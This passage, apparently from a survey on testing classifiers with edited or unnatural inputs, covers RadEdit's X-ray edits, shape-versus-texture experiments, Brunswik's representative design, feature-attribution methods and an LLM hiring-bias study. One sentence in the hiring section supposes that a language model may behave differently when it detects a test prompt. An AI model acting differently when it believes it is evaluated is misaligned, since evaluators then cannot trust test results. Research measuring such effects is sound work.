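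Letting a program choose the region to edit didn't solve the problem. DiffEdit, another diffusion editor, finds the region by comparing the model's predictions for two prompts. The regions it chose often included the drain and missed parts of the collapsed lung. They scored 18.4 on a scale where 100 means perfect overlap with a region marked by hand. Tuning DiffEdit's settings separately for each image raised the score to only 33.8.

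RadEdit uses two masks. The edit mask covers the collapsed lung, the keep mask covers the drain, and the rest of the image belongs to neither. The program adds noise to the original X-ray in steps and stores each noisy version. It also records the random part of each backward step, which helps the edited image keep the original's structure. Then it works backwards from the noisiest version. At each step it applies guidance towards the prompt, but only inside the edit mask:

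noise = edit mask × guided prediction + (1 − edit mask) × prediction without a prompt.

After removing some of this noise, it restores the drain from the stored version with the same amount of noise:

new image = keep mask × stored original + (1 − keep mask) × edited image.

The prompt therefore acts directly only on the diseased area, and the drain stays. The remaining area may change a little to fit its surroundings. This avoids the visible edges that DiffEdit sometimes leaves, because DiffEdit freezes everything outside its single mask. Finally, the program compares the change in the image with the change in the text, much as LANCE does, and discards edits where the two match poorly.

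Masks helped preserve the outline of the lungs when the experimenters edited X-rays of healthy lungs to add fluid. The edit should not change the outline, so they had a separate network trace it and compared the result with the true outline. The overlap was 95.5 out of 100 on the original X-rays, 93.9 after editing with RadEdit, which uses masks, and at most 80.1 with LANCE, which does not.

### Checking the edits with a second classifier

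Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to test two kinds of classifier. In the first experiment, all the training images with COVID-19 came from one source and all those without it from another, so a classifier could tell them apart by the position markers printed on the X-rays or by how much of the body was in view. RadEdit removed the signs of COVID-19 and kept everything outside the marked areas, which gave 2,774 disease-free images that looked like those from the COVID-19 source. In the second experiment, it removed the collapsed lung and kept the drain. This gave about 630 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, whereas the real test set contained only 16.

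Each experiment also included a control classifier, trained in a way that should make it depend less on the shortcut. For COVID-19, the control's training images with and without the disease came from the same source. For collapsed lungs, the control was trained on a different dataset and was also trained to outline the collapsed area and the drain. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

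| Task | Classifier | Real images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Shortcut-dependent | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19 | Control | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Collapsed lung | Shortcut-dependent | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Collapsed lung | Control | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The control classifiers labelled most of the edited images correctly. If the shortcut-dependent classifiers had scored low because the editing left signs of disease behind, or added an artifact that classifiers in general mistake for disease, the controls would have failed too. The controls don't rule out an artifact that affects only the shortcut-dependent classifiers, which learned from different images. For collapsed lungs, however, earlier research on real X-rays had found that classifiers do much worse when there is a drain and no disease.

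The scores of 74.4 and 76.0 are close, but they are hard to compare because the real test set contains both sick and healthy patients, while every edited image is supposed to be healthy. A classifier that called every X-ray healthy would score 100% on the edited images. It would be fairer to compare the control's score on edited images with its score on real healthy ones. The control's accuracy on the edited COVID-19 images also varied by about 8 points between runs.

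For collapsed lungs, the control's accuracy fell by 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues take this as a sign that the control still depends slightly on the drain, but leftover disease could produce the same drop. The keep mask includes a five-pixel margin around the drain, and the program restores that area last, so a narrow strip of the original image remains where a drain crosses the collapsed part of the lung.

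The main weakness of masks is that they work only if the features occupy different parts of the image, which Pérez-García and colleagues state as an assumption. A drain and a collapsed lung mostly meet this condition, because the drain is a thin tube and most of the collapsed lung lies beside it. No mask can separate features that share pixels, such as the colour and shape of a heart or the age and gender of a face. The person drawing the mask also has to know which feature to protect, so masks cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

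## What did the texture and shape experiments measure?

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture are confounded. In the best-known experiment to separate them, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave objects the texture of other objects and tested which feature decides the label a convolutional neural network (CNN) assigns. CNNs detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones layer by layer. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly recognise textures, whereas many researchers had assumed that the larger patterns were the shapes of objects. Later studies dispute whether the experiment's images could support that conclusion.

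### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks and people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have no texture. The networks did much worse on both, but they had never seen such pictures in training, so unfamiliarity could explain their low scores. The experimenters therefore made cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs. These are off-diagonal inputs, with the shape of one category and the texture of another.

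The experiments used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. For each category, ten photographs of objects on a white background supplied the shapes and three photographs supplied the textures. An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur. Most manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their "texture" was a picture of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. A photograph was used only if all four networks in the main test labeled it correctly.

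A technique called style transfer combined the two photographs. It adjusts an image's pixels until a CNN's responses resemble its responses to the object photograph at each location, which preserves the layout. The correlations between the responses, averaged over the whole image, must also resemble those for the texture photograph. Because these averages don't depend on position, the texture spreads everywhere, including the background. There were five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of categories, or 1,280 in total. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, leaving 1,200.

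Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues summarised the answers of people and networks as

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

The people's shape bias was 95.9%. The networks' was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

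To find out where the networks' preference came from, the experimenters repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This leaves most of the object's shape intact but makes its texture useless for predicting the label. They used a different type of style transfer from the one used for the conflict images, so that a network couldn't do well on those images just because it had been trained on the same technique. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. As a check, they trained a network that processes only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10.0% of repainted ones, so the repainting had removed most of the small-scale clues.

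### What the ratio leaves out

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. If one network gives 300 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 800 others, its shape bias is 75%. If a second network gives 600 shape answers and 600 texture answers, its shape bias is 50%, although it gave twice as many shape answers. Shape bias can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures without getting better at recognising shapes.

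The results of texture and shape experiments depend heavily on how much texture the pictures contain. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained small CNNs on drawings that each contained two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, then tested them on drawings that paired features from different classes. The networks tended to follow whichever feature covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. Swapping the sizes of the large and small features reversed the preferences.

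Features are easy to measure in these drawings by counting pixels, because each feature has its own, but a cat's shape and the elephant skin inside it share pixels. Wolff and Wolff assume that the amount of shape is proportional to the length of an object's edges and the amount of texture to its area. Halving an object's width and height then halves the amount of shape but leaves only a quarter of the texture. They tested this by altering the original cue-conflict images and giving each version to the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. They report the shape bias and the share of images that received either a shape or a texture answer, and the other columns can be calculated from these two figures.

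| Change to the images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Background made white | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66% |
| Background replaced with a landscape | 32% | 26% | 41% | 55% |
| White background, object at half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 88% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89% |

Erasing the texture around the object alone changed the network's preference from texture to shape. But it also made the outline stand out, so neither 21% nor 66% is the network's "true" shape bias. The last two rows show the weakness of the ratio, since shrinking the object further cut shape answers from 50% to 38% but slightly raised the shape bias.

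However, the amount of texture can't by itself explain why people and networks differed, since both saw the same images. Geirhos and colleagues had also run a control without background texture, in which they cut texture photographs to the silhouettes of other objects and left the rest white. People still preferred the shape, and the networks still preferred the texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff reply that the control put shape at a disadvantage because a silhouette lacks an object's internal contours, which style transfer keeps.

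### What else the texture contained

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object to the texture in the background. They add that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. The rows of bottles, for example, contain the outlines of bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised a small bottle shape, which the formula counts as a texture answer.

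Their remaining objection is that people answered by clicking icons, which were simple pictures of objects and may have led them to look for matching shapes. In another of the 2018 controls, Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group to ignore the shapes and choose the category of the texture, and this group still leaned substantially towards shape. That makes it less likely that the icons created the preference, but doesn't rule it out, because this group saw the same icons. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own study of people, but they didn't repeat the conflict test with those names, so the size of the icons' effect remains unknown.

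### Weakening one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues use a method called suppression. They weaken one feature and measure how much accuracy remains, instead of setting two features against each other. They cut a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces to disrupt global shape, or use a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the contour of a paw. They weaken texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

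| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

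ConvNeXtV2 is a modern CNN, and MobileNetV3 is a small one. Swin and the version of CLIP tested are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training or newer designs can greatly reduce this dependence. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

The comparison between columns is less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a sample of ImageNet photographs, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both features could therefore lose much more accuracy from the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between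 the pieces. They also note that some modern training methods hide parts of images, which may have prepared the newer networks for the shuffle.

Suppression can also miss a feature that a network uses. A network might give "cat" 5 points for a cat's shape and 6 points for a cat's texture, and score "elephant" the same way. For an ordinary cat image, "cat" gets 11 points. With the texture removed it gets 5, which is still more than any other label gets, so accuracy doesn't fall. But for a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 6 points and "cat" gets 5. The network would have a shape bias of 0% in the conflict test and no measurable reliance on texture in the suppression test. Both results would be correct, because the conflict test measures which feature determines the label when shape and texture disagree, while the suppression test measures whether the network stays accurate without one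 of them.

Suppressing two features together reduces this problem. Burgert and colleagues did this with ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s that they had trained further on other collections of ordinary photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture and very low with only colour. This supports their conclusion, although the unequal strengths still matter. By contrast, networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture, and networks trained on medical images more on colour.

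### Showing each feature on its own

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in a sample of the original cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. If people in the original experiments couldn't recognise the textures either, they had little choice but to answer with the shape. This may explain part of the human preference for shape, and why people told to choose the texture still leaned towards the shape.

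Kim and colleagues also criticise how the test scores the networks' answers. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, but the usual scoring considers only those that belong to the 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and rabbits aren't among the categories, the scoring records "cat". With all labels allowed, the CNNs' first choice matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21% on average, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. But the restriction can have little effect on the ratio. ResNet-50's shape bias was 19% with all labels and 22% with the restricted ones. The restriction reversed the order of two similar networks, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which differed by about one point either way.

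In place of conflict images, Kim and colleagues show each feature separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black. The texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A network's score is the average of 1 ÷ rank, where the rank is the position of the correct label in the network's ordering of all labels. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.58. Here are the scores of four networks with the ResNet-50 design, beside their shape bias on the original conflict images:

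| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape score | Texture score | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ImageNet and repainted ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| A modern training recipe | 0.85 | 0.64 | 20% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The modern recipe made the network much better at recognising shapes, but the old ratio, shape bias, hardly changed because the network also got better at recognising textures. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples so that small changes no longer fool the network, more than tripled the shape bias but made the network worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

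Among newer designs, a Swin transformer scored 0.80 for shape and 0.75 for texture. Large models trained on huge image collections, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, also scored higher for shape than for texture on the new images. On the original conflict images, the CLIP models' results were inconsistent.

These scores also have weaknesses. The shape score comes from hourglasses and the texture score from strawberries, so a difference between them may reflect how hard the categories are. Kim and colleagues validate their test by showing that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raise the preference for shape. The suppression method of Burgert and colleagues did not consistently show this increase. This validation also assumes that the training methods work as intended, which is part of what such a test should establish. With less distinctive categories, the expected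 increases were no longer statistically significant.

### The same pieces in a different order

Contours on a black background still contain local details, such as the neck of an hourglass. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) isolates the overall arrangement by using pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A diffusion model generates both images at once. At each step it predicts the noise for each arrangement, and the program combines the predictions, so the pieces come to fit both animals.

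A network scores a point only if it labels both images in a pair correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get about one pair in 81 right. Ignoring texture doesn't help, because the two images contain identical pieces. A network limited to small patches scored near chance, so the others probably did not succeed by using the seams between pieces.

This score varied widely across 86 networks, even among those with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained to match images with texts, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were 76.4% and 75.0%, respectively. The best networks came close to human performance.

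Doshi and colleagues also tested networks trained on repainted images. These networks had a much higher shape bias than ordinary networks but scored hardly better, if at all, on the anagrams. In Kim and colleagues' test, however, adding repainted images to the training set raised the shape score from 0.56 to 0.73. This training may teach a network to use contours but not how the parts of an object fit together, which would explain both results.

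### What survives of the 2018 claim

People and ImageNet-trained CNNs answered differently when given the same images with conflicting shape and texture, and none of the criticisms overturns that finding. The icons and the unrecognisable textures may have exaggerated people's preference for shape. The finding doesn't mean that a ResNet-50 uses shape for 22% of its decisions on ordinary photographs, or that it would do badly without texture. Whether tests on such unusual images can support any conclusion about ordinary ones is a wider question.

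Burgert and colleagues dispute the idea that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture. This contradicts Geirhos and colleagues less than the paper's title suggests, since they had blamed the training data for the bias, because the same design preferred shape after training on repainted images. ResNet-50's improvement under modern training supports that explanation.

The two papers also agree more than their titles suggest about what the older networks used. The 2018 paper contrasted local texture with global shape. In the suppression test, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy on photographs cut into nine shuffled pieces, but only 28% with 36 pieces. Both results fit a network that depends mostly on details smaller than the object. The papers disagree about whether to call a detail the size of an eye or a paw "texture" or "local shape", and the conflict images can't settle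 this because their textures contained both.

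## Do answers on unnatural inputs show what a classifier does on natural ones?

Suppose someone could edit a photo to move a cow from grass to sand, with the right shadow and no trace of the edit. If the classifier's output changed, the new background must have caused the change. But the classifier was never trained on cows on sand, and the mechanism that produces its output for this photo may differ from the one that normally produces "cow". Psychologists argued about the same problem in experiments on people in the 1940s and 1950s.

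### Brunswik's objection

*Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, by the psychologist Egon Brunswik (1956), objects that laboratory experiments replace the natural relations between variables with artificial ones. Many of its examples concern how people judge size. A distant object projects a smaller image onto the retina than a near object of the same size. In one classic experiment, however, people compare two lines at the same distance, so the physically longer line always has the longer retinal image. The experimenter has thereby created feature confounding. Brunswik called such variables artificially tied and noted that nobody can then tell which of them a person is responding to.

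Placing one line six times as far away as the other separates physical size from the size of the retinal image, much as an off-diagonal input separates two features. Brunswik accepted that this is a crucial experiment on which of the two people respond to, but he warned that the result depends on the sizes and distances the experimenter happened to choose. Experimenters also separate variables that go together in life. In a study of how people judge personality from photographs, all the men wore the same clothing, which removed any natural connection between dress and character.

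According to Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Brunswik thought this mattered because he believed that people adapt to the correlations around them and switch to another cue when the usual one is missing. For example, a judge deciding on bail may consider a defendant's ties to the community, but go by the defendant's age when those ties are unknown. An experiment that left out community ties would make age seem more important than it is in ordinary cases.

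Brunswik's alternative, representative design, is to sample situations from a person's normal environment and leave the correlations alone. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopping her at random moments to ask the size of whatever object was in view. This produced 180 situations. The researcher then separates the variables statistically, for instance with a partial correlation, which relates a response R to a cue A after allowing for another cue B:

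r(R, A | B) = [r(R, A) − r(R, B) · r(A, B)] ÷ √[(1 − r(R, B)²)(1 − r(A, B)²)].

If A and B always agree, r(A, B) is 1 and r(R, A) equals r(R, B). The top and bottom of the fraction are then both zero, so the formula gives no answer. Brunswik's method therefore works only when A and B are not perfectly correlated, though he expected perfect correlations to be rare outside the laboratory.

### The cost of leaving correlations alone

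Even when two features don't always occur together, a strong correlation between them greatly increases the number of photographs needed to separate their effects. If half the photographs show cows and the background matches the animal in 95% of all the photographs, the correlation between animal and background is 0.9. In a linear analysis, the variance of each feature's estimated weight is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3 times what it would be if the features were independent, so the experimenter needs about five times as many photographs for the same precision. The factor rises to about 25 at 99%, and at 100% the two weights can't be estimated separately with any number of photographs.

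McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, makes this criticism with the example of a university committee that judges applicants by test scores and grades. Applicants who do well or badly on both reveal little about how much weight a committee member gives each. The most informative applicants would have a perfect test score (1600) and a grade average of 0, or the lowest score and perfect grades. But these combinations are absurd, and experts may respond arbitrarily or dismiss the exercise. McClelland suggests limiting the extremes to plausible ones, or adding a few of them to a representative sample. An applicant with a score of 1450 and an average of 2.85 is believable and can still expose disagreements within the committee.

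A classifier can't dismiss the exercise. It returns a label for any input, and an arbitrary label looks like any other.

Representative sampling also requires defining the population of situations, and Dhami and colleagues report that Brunswik admitted he had not done this precisely in his own study of size. They favour deciding case by case when to use his method, and describe hybrids of it and experiments that vary conditions systematically. One hybrid, an experiment with schematic faces, left out the unrealistic combinations of features. The argument continues, and *Representative design* (Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, 2024) defends Brunswik's method as a realistic alternative to systematic experiments.

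### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers in machine learning have the same disagreement about feature attribution, which divides a classifier's output among the features of the input. A popular method uses Shapley values, which game theorists designed to divide a payoff among players. A program starts with all the features unknown, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

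There are two ways to calculate the expected output when only some features are known. If S is the set of known features, x their values and X a randomly drawn input, then

observational: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The observational version fills in the unknown features with values that normally accompany the known ones, while the interventional version draws those values without regard to the known features.

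Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two with a simple example. Two yes-or-no features always agree, each is present half the time, and the classifier outputs the value of the first and ignores the second. If the first is a cow's shape and the second is grass, the expected outputs for a cow on grass are:

| Features known | Observational | Interventional |
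|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the observational version, grass adds 0.5 if the program reveals it first and nothing if the program reveals it second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The shape also gets 0.25, although the classifier uses only the shape. In the interventional version, grass gets 0 and the shape gets 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is right, whether or not anyone could separate the features in the world. They reason that the numbers fed into a program cause its output, regardless of why cows stand on grass, and a person can set those numbers at will. But the 0.5 in the third row is the average of the outputs for a cow on grass and a camel on grass, and camels on grass never occur in the data. The calculation gives the right credit only because it includes this off-diagonal input.

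Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Someone whose loan application was rejected, for example, wants to know what the bank's model responded to. Chen and colleagues trained a model on real loans to predict who would default, then changed up to ten of each applicant's features to the average value, starting with the one that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional values than by conditional ones.

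In their other example, a biologist wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the others, including some of the 40. The observational values spread credit across each group and identified more of the 40. The biologist is interested in the disease and uses the model only to study it.

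Whether a classifier uses a shortcut is a question about the model, so the interventional version suits it better. However, the loan experiment is weak evidence that this version can be trusted on unnatural inputs. The loan model added up its features with fixed weights, so an odd combination could not change how it used any of them. A neural network might use a feature differently when the combination is odd.

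*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes causal relevance from statistical association and predictive usefulness, which at least makes clear which of the three a score is meant to measure.

### Shuffled features and extrapolation

Another common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the inputs and see how much accuracy falls. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) object that shuffling produces impossible inputs when features are correlated. If the data include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men. The model then has to extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data.

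To show the effect, they generated 200 points with two features, x₁ and x₂, whose correlation was 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ was irrelevant. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each rectangle. Where points were plentiful, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the empty corner where x₁ was high and x₂ was low, the predictions depended on both features.

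This happens because a rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend to training points outside it. In some trees it extends to points where both features are high, and in others to points where both are low. Changing x₂ therefore changes the forest's prediction in the corner, and shuffling makes an irrelevant feature seem important. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 small neural networks, which failed differently. Their predictions disagreed much more with one another far from the data than near it.

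The forest does use x₂ in the corner, so the importance score accurately reflects what the forest does there. But the score is misleading about the process that produced the data and about how the forest behaves on ordinary inputs.

Hooker and Mentch recommend choosing new values that fit the other features, or retraining the model without the feature. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) develops the first idea. Its method rescales the features so that no new value falls outside the range of the data, then predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. In an example with a correlation of 0.95, the new points stayed among the original ones.

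These remedies help when features are correlated, but they fail when the features always match. The grass then predicts the cow's shape perfectly, which leaves nothing to shuffle. Retraining without the shape doesn't help either, because the new classifier can do equally well using the grass. Both features would get an importance of zero, even if the original classifier depended entirely on one of them.

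### Removing words from a text

Many methods for explaining text classifiers remove words, or replace them with a placeholder called a mask, and measure how much the classifier's confidence falls. The resulting texts look nothing like the training data. Critics have often said this makes it impossible to know whether confidence fell because information was missing or because the text was strange.

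Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this criticism is too weak. For a particular trained network there is no ambiguity, because replacing the words changed its output. A network trained on masked texts might have responded differently, but it would be a different network.

Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data. Suppose developers train a network to label single words as positive or negative. To explain its answer, they replace the only word with a mask, which never appeared in this training. The network's output for the mask depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from, and so does every explanation based on that output.

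To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues trained a second set of networks on each text and a copy of it with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and improved robustness to missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Training on incomplete texts also changed the explanations. In one test, the networks had to decide how one sentence related to another, and a random search looked for small sets of words that would keep them as confident as the full text did. The sets it found made the ordinary networks 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. For the networks trained on incomplete texts, even the best sets it found lowered confidence by 15.4 points. In a test on another dataset, the search looked for the words whose removal reduced confidence most. Removing them lowered confidence by 55.8 points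 in the ordinary networks and 31.6 points in the others.

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push a network's confidence to an extreme. A short list of "important" words may therefore depend heavily on how the network reacts to incomplete texts. Their remedy, training the network on such inputs, is less useful for images of cows on sand, because the training labels would teach the classifier which feature to follow and so change its dependence on the background before the experimenter could test it.

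### A shape detector that fails on composites

Even a perfect edit can lead to the wrong conclusion, as an invented classifier shows. Suppose its score is 3a + b, where a comes from a shape detector and b from a ground detector. A positive score means "cow" and a negative one "camel". In natural photographs, a is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and b is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The shape detector works despite small changes in the scene, but it almost stops working when a cow is on sand or a camel is on grass.

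| Image | a | b | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 4 | Cow |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −4 | Camel |
| Cow on sand | 0.1 | −1 | −0.7 | Camel |
| Camel on grass | −0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | Cow |

The shape supplies three of the four points in every natural photograph, but the outputs match the background on both kinds of off-diagonal input the experimenter tested. These results make it look as though the classifier follows the background. If the shape detector had kept working on these inputs, their scores would have been 2 and −2, and the outputs would have matched the animal.

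Conversely, a classifier can pass the test while depending mostly on grass in natural photographs. If the score were a + 3b and the ground detector failed on composites, the classifier would label both off-diagonal images by their shape.

Pasting the cow onto a different meadow wouldn't reveal the problem, because the shape detector works on any meadow. Something similar happens in practice. Hooker and Mentch's random forest followed x₁ near the data but partly followed x₂ elsewhere. The texture experiments are open to the same doubt, because a network's shape detectors may not work on a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

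One way to avoid the failure is to make changes too small to disturb either detector. Fading the grass until b falls from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.1, while weakening the shape by the same proportion lowers it by 0.3. These drops recover the true 3-to-1 ratio of the weights. But Hooker and Mentch point out that small changes will show no effect if a feature affects the output only beyond some threshold and no natural input is near it.

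### When the features never part

The invented case seems to show that composites gave the wrong answer, but only because we knew the formula in advance. If shape and ground always match in nature, someone who saw only the answers on natural inputs would have no reason to prefer 3a + b to a + 3b. Brunswik's method can't help either, because it needs exceptions and there are none.

The claim that the classifier "uses shape on natural inputs" must therefore be about something other than its answers to those inputs. It could be about the answers the classifier would give to unnatural inputs where the features don't occur together, or about the computation inside the network.

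Looking inside the classifier doesn't completely remove the difficulty. In natural photographs, a is 1 whenever there is a cow, but also whenever there is grass. Calling it a shape detector means claiming that it responds to the shape and not to the grass, and the obvious test is a cow without grass. The detector in the example nearly fails this test. A critic could reasonably say that it detects cows on grass, and that the classifier never used shape alone.

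There is still evidence for calling the classifier a shape detector. It might rely on the animal's pixels, and slight changes to the cow's outline might affect its output when slight changes to the ground do not. This evidence describes how the network handles images close to natural ones, while the composites show how it handles images far from them. Both descriptions can be correct, and they conflict only if we assume the classifier uses a single rule for all inputs.

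### Predicting behaviour and describing a mechanism

Which evidence is better depends on what the experimenter wants to know. To predict a classifier's future behaviour, the test images should resemble the ones it will meet. If it will only ever see cows on grass and camels on sand, finding out which rule it follows won't improve the prediction. If someone plans to use it at the seaside, a flawless image of a cow on sand is a good test. The classifier in the example will call such cows camels, and to predict that error, the experimenter doesn't need to know whether it gives more weight to the background or has a broken shape detector.

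An image of a cow on sand can be unnatural for the training data but natural among the inputs the classifier later receives. The value of an image of a cat with elephant skin depends instead on what it reveals about how the classifier works.

As evidence about the mechanism, the same result shows only that the output follows the ground in these composites, not that the classifier ignores shape. Testing more kinds of background would help. If cows and camels on a plain grey wall get the right labels, the classifier can recognise them without grass or sand, and the failure on the wrong ground needs another explanation. If they get the wrong labels, the result is less informative, because the grey wall may also have disabled the shape detector.

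### Realistic and sparse prompts

A test of a language model can be unrealistic even when the edited feature is ordinary. Replacing one name with another leaves a résumé natural, but the instructions given to the model with it may be very different from those an employer would use.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much realistic detail in a prompt affects bias in a model's hiring decisions. Earlier researchers had found that instructing a model to ignore race and gender largely removed this bias. Karvonen and Marks ran similar tests, with names signalling race and gender on real résumés, and included an instruction against bias in every prompt. The models showed little bias when the prompts were sparse. The realistic prompts added details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture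 from its public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

With these additions, interview rates differed by as much as 12% between groups. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The results from sparse prompts were accurate for sparse prompts, but they were a poor guide to the effect of a name in the conditions under which companies use these models. Brunswik made the same objection to holding everything else constant.

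Particular combinations of the added details also strengthened or changed the bias unpredictably, so no single figure can describe a model's bias in hiring. The realistic prompts are only a small selection of the possible ones. A model may also behave differently on a sparse prompt if it detects that the prompt is a test.

Karvonen and Marks then studied models whose internal values they could edit. They averaged each model's internal values for different groups on a separate set of simple, artificial prompts and took the difference as a direction for race or gender. While the model processed a realistic prompt, they shifted its internal values along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The bias usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. The direction found in simple prompts therefore still affected decisions in realistic ones. In this case, it was a better guide to the models'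 behavior in realistic prompts than their decisions in simple prompts, which had shown little sign of bias.

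## How can the effect of a feature be told from an editing artifact?

Few edits are perfect, and a classifier may respond to a flaw in the edit instead of the feature the experimenter meant to change. The change in its output therefore has three parts:

observed change = effect of the feature + effect of off-target changes + effect of traces of the construction.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cow on grass a "cow" score of 0.90. A diffusion model replaces the grass with sand, and the score falls to 0.40. The experimenter sees only the total drop of 0.50, which has three causes. The loss of the grass accounts for 0.25. Another 0.10 comes from harsher light, which the diffusion model added because most beaches in its training data were sunny. The other 0.15 comes from a slight blur that the diffusion model leaves wherever it repaints.

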